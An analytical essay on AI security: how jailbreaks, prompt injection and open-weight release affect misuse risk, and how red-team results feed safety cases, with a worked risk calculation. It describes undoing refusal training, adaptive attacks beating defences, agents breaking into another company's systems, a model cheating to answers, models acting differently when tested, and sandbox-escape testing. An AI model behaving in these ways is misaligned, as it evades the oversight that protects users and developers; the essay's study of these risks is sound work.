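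Four out of six is a high rate of rediscovery, and Rescorla's argument against publishing flaws depended on rediscovery being rare. If people who run similar models tend to find the same flaws, a researcher who keeps a flaw secret cannot count on it staying hidden, and the case for a quick repair is much stronger. But one program with six flaws is very little evidence, and the result doesn't show how many false alarms the tool raised or whether criminals' tools would have found the same four.

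AI can also help attackers exploit flaws that others have found. Google publishes the source code of its Android patches within 48 hours of each bulletin, and Cybernews warns that attackers with AI can then work out fairly quickly what each patch fixes. Faster discovery therefore makes it more urgent to get fixes onto people's phones, which is the slowest part of the process.

The number of patches varies too much from month to month to show the effect of AI. *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports about a ninth as many flaws as the 216 Google fixed in November. That difference does not mean Android's security changed by the same factor, and the totals do not show how many of the flaws an AI system found.

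The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of what would happen if AI made searching for flaws ten times as effective. In that example, a program has 1,000 flaws and programmers add 277 a year. The number of flaws would eventually settle at about 100 instead of 1,000, but in the first year the developers would have to repair about 1,100, four times as many as before. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who may not be able to keep up. Attackers could use similar tools to find the same flaws, and a phone that no longer receives updates would remain vulnerable to all of them.

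## Which causes of that improvement are present for AI models

Ordinary software became harder to attack because its makers found flaws, got repairs to most of their users and, in Android's case, kept programmers from adding new flaws of the most common kind. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can find flaws and deliver repairs at least as well as a software maker can. But there is no agreed way to keep new flaws of the most common kind out of a language model, and a developer who publishes a model's weights also gives up the ability to get repairs to most users.

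Users of a hosted model don't have to install updates. The provider also avoids the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it, since it can retrain a classifier without publishing the change. AI has made that gap more dangerous for ordinary software. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that the model GLM-5.3 turned fixes that Firefox users had not yet received into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

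Providers can also see how people misuse their product, whereas a company that sold software on disks had no record of what buyers did with it. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 the first large espionage campaign in which AI did almost all of the hacking. The attackers used Anthropic's own model, so the company could study their instructions and close their accounts. But a provider can count only the misuse it recognises. An engineer knows that something went wrong when a program crashes, but a successful jailbreak may produce an ordinary-looking answer.

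### Models that nobody can recall

If a developer finds a jailbreak in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, it can publish a better version but cannot make people use it. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack doesn't want the patched version, unlike the owner of an old Android phone, who usually wants the latest patch but can't get it.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how soon such people can expect an open model as capable as the best hosted ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had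 been six to ten months behind.

It is unclear whether the gap is still closing. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an average lag in general ability of four months in early 2026, up from about three in October 2025. For cyberattacks, Barry compared Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found a lag of six to seven months.

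The gap between models varies widely from test to test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners four months earlier. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes a November test in which an open DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent of the objectives in two simulated networks, against 81 per cent for a restricted OpenAI model. But The Decoder reports that the open model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested it together.

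Even a lag of several months is short compared with how fast the best models improve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no humans defended the network, and a misconfigured router made the attack easier than AISI intended. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar abilities will appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

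Open models also have weaker safeguards from the start. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests, and that people with access to the weights can often undo refusal training easily. Anthropic's researchers made an altered version of GLM-5.3 that refused less and still did most of its normal work. An attacker may not need to alter the model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the official version refused none of the 13 attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it, though it completed only three.

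A developer can still delay publishing a model's weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay gave defenders a little time, but Z.ai cannot control copies that people have since downloaded.

Weak safeguards on one model reduce the value of strong safeguards on another. A repair to Firefox protects its users even if another browser has many vulnerabilities, but a repair to Claude doesn't protect the victim of a cyberattack if the attacker can use another model that is good enough for the job. FAR.AI's tests showed that some companies' models are far easier to jailbreak than others, so an attacker has little reason to start with the best-defended one. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant said that hackers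 on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak. This is some evidence that attackers are interested in weakly defended models, but it doesn't show that any attack succeeded.

Safeguards on the best hosted models are therefore most useful for abilities that attackers can't yet get elsewhere. They give defenders a few months to use those abilities first. Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July.

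### The search for a root fix

*Security Mindset*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes what can happen when programmers block attacks without understanding their cause. Its author, who writes as elspood, had tested companies' security for more than 20 years. At one company, elspood reported the same cross-site scripting flaw every year. In cross-site scripting, an attacker types program code into something a website will display, such as the details of an order, and other people's browsers run it. Each year the company's programmers added a more complicated filter to catch the latest attack, and the next year elspood got past it.

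Web pages use certain characters, such as angle brackets, to mark commands. The right repair, which was also simpler, was for the website to replace each of these characters in a customer's text with a code for displaying it, so that the browser shows the text and does not run it. The programmers don't have to know what the next attacker will write, but they do have to use the right code for each place in the page where text can appear.

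elspood concludes that lists of forbidden inputs are useless but that people should make them anyway, because programmers needed many examples of failed filters before they understood what a correct repair looked like. On this view, collecting and patching jailbreaks might eventually lead researchers to a root fix. A commenter objected that a few people had known the right repair for cross-site scripting from the beginning, which is not true of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. elspood replied that even those people had needed time to define it precisely enough to cover every case.

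Cross-site scripting closely resembles prompt injection, since in both a machine treats data as an instruction. But the grammar of web pages is exact, so a program can tell which characters begin a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, and the same sentence can be either. Williams-King and colleagues similarly compare prompt injection to memory errors. They argue that a defender cannot win an arms race without a clear boundary between instructions and data, and should instead build an environment that has one.

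Developers have tried to train models to distinguish the instructions they should follow from other text. In 2024 OpenAI introduced Instruction Hierarchy, which trains a model to put the developer's instructions ahead of the user's, and the user's ahead of anything it reads in a web page or document. Williams-King and colleagues note that jailbreaks continued to exploit models' confusion about which text to obey. OpenAI's later models resist far more of the known prompt injections, but adaptive attacks nearly always defeated the trained defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Such training makes a model less likely to obey the wrong text, whereas a Rust compiler rejects many memory errors outright.

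Designs such as CaMeL come closer to removing a class of flaws, because they put the boundary in ordinary code outside the model. But they make agents less useful, whereas Rust saved Google's programmers time, so companies may adopt them more slowly than Android's developers adopted Rust.

Another possible root fix is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by removing material relevant to biological weapons from the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. On proxy tests of biological weapons knowledge, it worked about as well as safeguards added after training.

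Filtering's main advantage was that it was hard to undo. When the researchers trained the models further on text about biological threats, the filtering held up for as many as 10,000 updates of the weights and 300 million tokens, roughly the length of 2,000 long books. This was more than ten times better than the safeguards added after training. Filtering is therefore the one candidate here that could keep working after a developer publishes the weights, because whoever downloads the model would have to put the knowledge back.

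*Deep Ignorance* also reports that the filtered models could still use harmful information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker who already has the right documents can get help with them. The models were small compared with GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, about 46 times as many. These results don't show whether a model of that size could work out the missing facts from the ordinary biology it had read. Filtering also suits biology better than cyberattacks, because a developer can delete papers about dangerous pathogens and still have a useful model, but much of the knowledge needed to attack a program is also needed to repair one.

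elspood is pessimistic about any complete solution. One heading in the essay reads "Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible". The argument rests on the halting problem, a close relative of Rice's theorem that also limits what one program can decide about all others. A commenter answered that this only rules out a checker that always gives a correct yes or no. A checker may also answer "I don't know", and the programmer can then rewrite the program until the checker is able to confirm that it is secure. elspood largely agreed, and accepted that software with many or even all of the security properties people want could have formal proofs.

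The commenter was right, and the seL4 kernel is a practical example, but the reply helps much less with language models. Developers can't rewrite billions of weights the way a programmer can simplify a program until a proof succeeds, and they have no exact definition of harmful help to check the weights against.

### How much loss people can bear

Ordinary software improved over decades, while its flaws did a great deal of damage. elspood gives the example of TJX, an American retailer that suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but whose share price soon recovered. elspood complains that companies pay too little for such failures, but the case also shows that a business can survive one.

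AI strained this tolerance in October 2026, when so many critical vulnerabilities came to light that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that emergency response teams were overstretched, and suggests that this is what a working system looks like, with more people and money going into repairs. He expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. The losses will not fall evenly, however. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted by The Next Web, points out that a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

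Gradual repair works much less well when a single failure is a catastrophe. Suppose that one type of misuse causes 1,000 frauds in its first year, and that repairs halve the yearly number every two and a half years. There will be about 4,100 frauds in total, which is costly but bearable. Now suppose that another type has a 2 per cent chance of causing a mass-casualty attack in its first year, and that repairs reduce this chance at the same rate. The chance that at least one such attack ever happens is about 8 per cent, and half of that risk falls in the first two and a half years, before the repairs have had much effect. (The starting figures are invented.)

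Even this assumes that the repairs would come equally fast in both cases. Banks learn from thousands of frauds, but developers cannot wait for several biological attacks to learn which safeguards fail. elspood likewise argues that researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) will probably not get to study several real examples of each kind of failure, because the first one "has a high chance of killing us". A developer of a hosted model can learn something before anyone dies from jailbreaks that testers report and from suspicious conversations in its logs, but neither shows what people do with a downloaded model.

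### Where the gradual route fits

The history of ordinary software is a fair guide to most prompt injection. The victim is usually the agent's own user, who wants the flaw fixed, so even a company that runs an open-weight model has good reason to install a better version. Code outside the model can block some attacks however they are worded. The losses are mostly of money or data, except when an agent controls dangerous machinery.

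For fraud and everyday cybercrime, the comparison holds for society as a whole but not for the models. Once a comparable open model is on its way, patching a hosted model delays attackers by a few months at most. The lasting repairs are those that banks, software makers and hospitals make to their own systems, which can improve gradually, as Firefox and Android did. The comparison fits less well for attacks that could shut down a power grid or many hospitals at once, because people might die before anyone had learned from the first attack.

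The gradual route is a poor guide for biological weapons and anything else that could kill very large numbers of people. Even one successful attack may be too many, and the attacker could get help from whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. Developing a vaccine also takes much longer than updating a browser. AISI's estimates of the lag cover only cyberattacks, so they don't show how long strong safeguards on hosted models would keep comparable biological help out of reach. For these harms, developers have to prevent the first serious misuse by limiting access to hosted models and by deciding what knowledge a model should contain before they publish its weights.

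## What a red-team result can support in a safety case

For the most serious harms, a developer has to argue before release that misuse is unlikely, because it cannot wait to learn from the first attack. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind proposes making this argument with safety cases, which can include red-team results as evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties such a case to a given context, much as Karger and Schell accepted Multics only for cleared users. How much a red-team result contributes depends on what the developer wants to claim with it.

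### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

The weakest claim a red-team result can support is that known attacks fail. To support it, a developer runs a list of known attacks several times each against the version it will release, and has a grader who can recognise a harmful answer check the results. Schell's critique doesn't defeat this claim, because the claim covers only the attacks on the list. That limit also makes it poor evidence of safety, as adaptive attacks showed when they broke 12 defences.

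A developer claims more if it reports that a particular team, with stated access and hours, found nothing. Readers then need to know whether the team was trying hard and what would have counted as success. Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for this purpose asks what incentives the testers had, whether they had a time limit, how much computing they could use, and whether their resources matched those of a real adversary. Developers also haven't agreed on common measures. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* sets Anthropic's figure of 96 per cent of prompt injections prevented beside an OpenAI score of 0.86 for following the right instruction when two conflict, and nobody can say which is better. The penetrate-and-patch critique invalidates the inference that there is nothing to find, but not the report itself, which describes what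 happened.

A developer that states a minimum effort for an attack, such as 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak, is claiming that no method takes less, including methods its testers never thought of. That would be true only if real attackers were no more able than the testers, nobody shared a jailbreak, and no faster technique turned up later. Thousands of failed attempts can't establish this, because the statistical bound they give applies only to attackers who choose their inputs as the testers did. The critique therefore defeats the claim as a guaranteed minimum, but the developer can still estimate that people like the testers, starting from what the testers knew, will probably need about as long.

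A developer may instead claim that expected harm stays below a stated level. To support this claim, it must estimate how much effort a jailbreak takes, how many people will try, how long they will persist, how much the model would help them, how much damage a success would do, and how fast the developer can fix a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability does not refute the claim, which allows for some, but any mistake in the effort estimate carries over into the harm estimate. Expected harm can be low even where jailbreaks are easy, if the model has no dangerous knowledge, so this claim does not imply that jailbreaks take much effort.

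The strongest claim a safety case could make is that no attack exists. No amount of red-teaming can support this claim, and the penetrate-and-patch critique applies to it in full. Supporting it would require an exact specification and a proof that the model meets it on every input, and nobody has either for a chatbot's prose.

### From hours of attack to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to justify a claim about expected harm. The team included staff of the UK AI Security Institute. The paper describes a hypothetical developer whose main claim is that an AI assistant does not raise expected harm above some threshold T.

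The developer has to establish three claims. The first is that the assistant can add to the danger only by helping novices along one route to large-scale harm. The second is that the added danger stays below T as long as the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its own rules. The third is that the safeguards will remain in place. A novice here means someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. If the assistant could also help a state or a well-funded group, the developer would need a different argument for those users.

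Experts on the threat first write a set of requests that a novice on this route would make. Red-teamers try to get them answered, in any order, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Each red-teamer's results give a curve of requests answered against hours spent. The developer pays bonuses for success, drops contractors who do much worse than the others, and hires nobody who owns shares in the company. Apart from routine patching, it doesn't train the safeguards on the red-teamers' attacks, since the safeguards could then become good at stopping only these red-teamers.

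Account bans and daily patches would both distort the test. Banned testers would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, so the developer only tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the delay a ban would have caused, which a separate team measures. Daily patching would distort the test in the opposite direction, because a tester with a universal jailbreak could run through the whole set of requests before the next patch, whereas the experts estimate that a novice can use only about three answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore patches every 24 hours or after every three answers, whichever comes first.

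The next step turns hours into risk. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the average damage if one succeeds, and P the average chance of success. Then the risk R is

R = a × D × P

Clymer and colleagues write P as an integral, because the chance of success depends on how long a person persists and people differ in this. The developer works out R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds. (As printed, the formula for the world without the assistant uses the success rates for an unsafeguarded one, apparently by mistake.)

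Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. If a novice can make Q requests a day without safeguards, then r requests take him r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards takes a further E(r) days, then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

where p is the chance of success after that many days. He can get just as far as before, but later, and many people will have given up by then.

### The calculation with invented numbers

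The numbers in this example and in the table are invented. Suppose that 100 people a year make an attempt, and that 60 give up after 30 days, 30 after 90 days and ten after 270 days. Without safeguards, each would make two requests a day. The red team needed an average of one further day per request to get past the safeguards, so each request takes a day and a half instead of half a day, which is three times as long. Someone who persists for 90 days therefore gets only as far as they would have got in 30 days without safeguards.

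| Days before giving up | People a year | Chance of success, no assistant | Unsafeguarded assistant | Safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 90 | 30 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 270 | 10 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

Each of the lower two figures in the last column is the same as the unsafeguarded figure in the row above. The first figure is zero because 30 days of work with safeguards achieves what ten days did without them, and the example assumes that nobody can succeed in ten days.

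The unsafeguarded assistant adds 0.40 successful attacks a year and the safeguarded one adds 0.07, or about one every 14 years. If the threshold T is 0.1 a year, the developer may release the safeguarded assistant. But if each successful attack killed 1,000 people on average, 0.07 attacks a year would mean 70 expected deaths a year, and red-teaming cannot determine whether that is acceptable.

The red team measured only one of these inputs, the day per request. Clymer and colleagues would get most of the others from expert surveys, with help from tests of what the model can do. If 200 people a year made an attempt instead of 100, the added risk would be 0.14, above the threshold, even with the same assistant and safeguards.

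Repair time matters as well. Suppose that once a year somebody posts a universal jailbreak, and that until the developer repairs it the assistant adds risk at the unsafeguarded rate of 0.40. If the repair takes a month, the average over the year is

(11 × 0.07 + 1 × 0.40) / 12 ≈ 0.098

which is just under the threshold. If the repair takes two months, or there are two such jailbreaks in the year, the average is 0.125.

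This calculation assumes the danger rises as soon as the jailbreak appears. Clymer and colleagues instead simulate attackers who start at random times and are partway through their attempts when the safeguards fail. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a promise to repair the safeguards within one month left some margin. The developer in their example also promises to keep testing after release, to search social media and black markets for jailbreaks as an attacker would, and to restrict access if it can't repair the safeguards in time.

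The margin depends on the assumption that a novice benefits from only a fixed number of answers a day. It shrinks if he can save up his questions and ask them all on the day a jailbreak appears. Clymer and colleagues accept that the method is hard to apply where a few requests could cause great harm. They also leave open the case where the harm could follow within days, since a developer probably couldn't respond in time.

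### Weak testers and models that notice a test

Clymer and colleagues require the red-teamers to be more capable, on average, than individual novices. A company can meet that standard by hiring professionals. But a novice can copy a jailbreak instead of finding his own, so the testers also have to match the most capable person willing to publish one, who may not intend any harm. The testers' ability matters most when they fail to break the system. The Air Force's tiger teams succeeded, so they didn't have this problem.

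If the red team in the example had been weaker and had needed four days per request instead of one, everything would have taken nine times as long as without safeguards. People who persisted for 270 days would have a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the same as with no assistant, and nobody else would have any. The developer would report that its product added no risk. But if real attackers needed only one day per request, the true figure would still be 0.07. A developer can therefore get a better result by hiring poor testers, so outsiders have good reason to ask who the testers were.

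Capability tests have the same weakness. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, objects to a 24-hour experiment in which testers let the model sit idle for eight hours, because a smart user would have stepped in. If testers get less out of a model than attackers will, the table's unsafeguarded figures are too low, and so are the safeguarded figures calculated from them.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI tells developers to track this, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

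### What developers claimed in 2026

Published claims about expected harm rarely include a calculation like Clymer and colleagues'. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that catastrophic risks "remain low given our current mitigations", but it gives no threshold for "low", so a critic cannot tell what finding would show the claim to be wrong. Similarly, the claim that Fable 5's cyber safeguards were "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break gives no estimate of the effort required.

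Other claims compare a model with its predecessors, and such comparisons can be true whether or not the models are safe. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5's overall performance on its safeguard tests as comparable to Sonnet 4.6's. The blog 4o4-ai quotes the GPT-5.5 system card as referring to "our strongest set of safeguards to date".

The companies' frameworks for deciding on a release are no more exact. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with a High level of dangerous capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* aims to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". The most informative statements are often plain reports of what testers did, such as OpenAI's admission that the UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.6 Sol in every round.

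OpenAI proposed a more demanding requirement on 28 September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match.

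The procedure has some safeguards against wishful thinking. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk independently. The training team must respond to the report, and then senior reviewers examine the case. Any one of them can veto the run. If a new vulnerability might invalidate the case, the developer must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

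These guidelines cover training rather than release, so red-teaming serves a different purpose in them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to use versions of the model saved during training to attack the sandboxes that confine it. Schell's critique applies here too, since one version's failure to escape is weak evidence that a more capable version would also fail. But a sandbox, unlike a model's refusal, is ordinary software that engineers could partly verify.

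By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. Two days earlier, it had signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims Apollo will assess. One is that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour, which is a claim that a stated team of six people found nothing over four months. The other three concern what training rewarded, what models have done in use inside the company, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour, so the conclusion would not rest on red-teaming alone. Apollo will publish its methods and limitations, though OpenAI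 may ask it to remove confidential evidence. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they get less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

OpenAI has since gone further, proposing that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal leaves enforcement open, and someone would also have to define "adequate". In September, OpenAI had suggested that international standards could supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

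### Is a rough number better than none?

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than no model. This is persuasive when the alternative is just to call the risk "low". A critic who thinks 100 attempts a year is too few can put in another number and see whether the conclusion changes. If a new team finds a jailbreak in ten hours, the developer can rerun the calculation. A company that releases a model has already judged the risk acceptable, so it has made an estimate even if it hasn't written one down.

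People may mistake a guess for a measurement. If experts could only put the number of attempts between 10 and 1,000 a year, the added risk in the example would lie between 0.007 and 0.7, a range that runs from far below the threshold to far above it. The developer could assume the worst case, but Clymer and colleagues worry that evaluations that do this too often will raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

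Some comparisons hold despite this uncertainty. The number of attempts and the damage from each success multiply the risk equally with and without safeguards, so in the example the safeguards remove 82.5 per cent of the added risk whether 10 people make an attempt or 1,000. That percentage still depends on the red team's figure of one day per request and on the guesses about persistence and success, but a developer could use it to choose between two sets of safeguards. To decide whether to release the model at all, the developer would also need to know roughly how many people will try.
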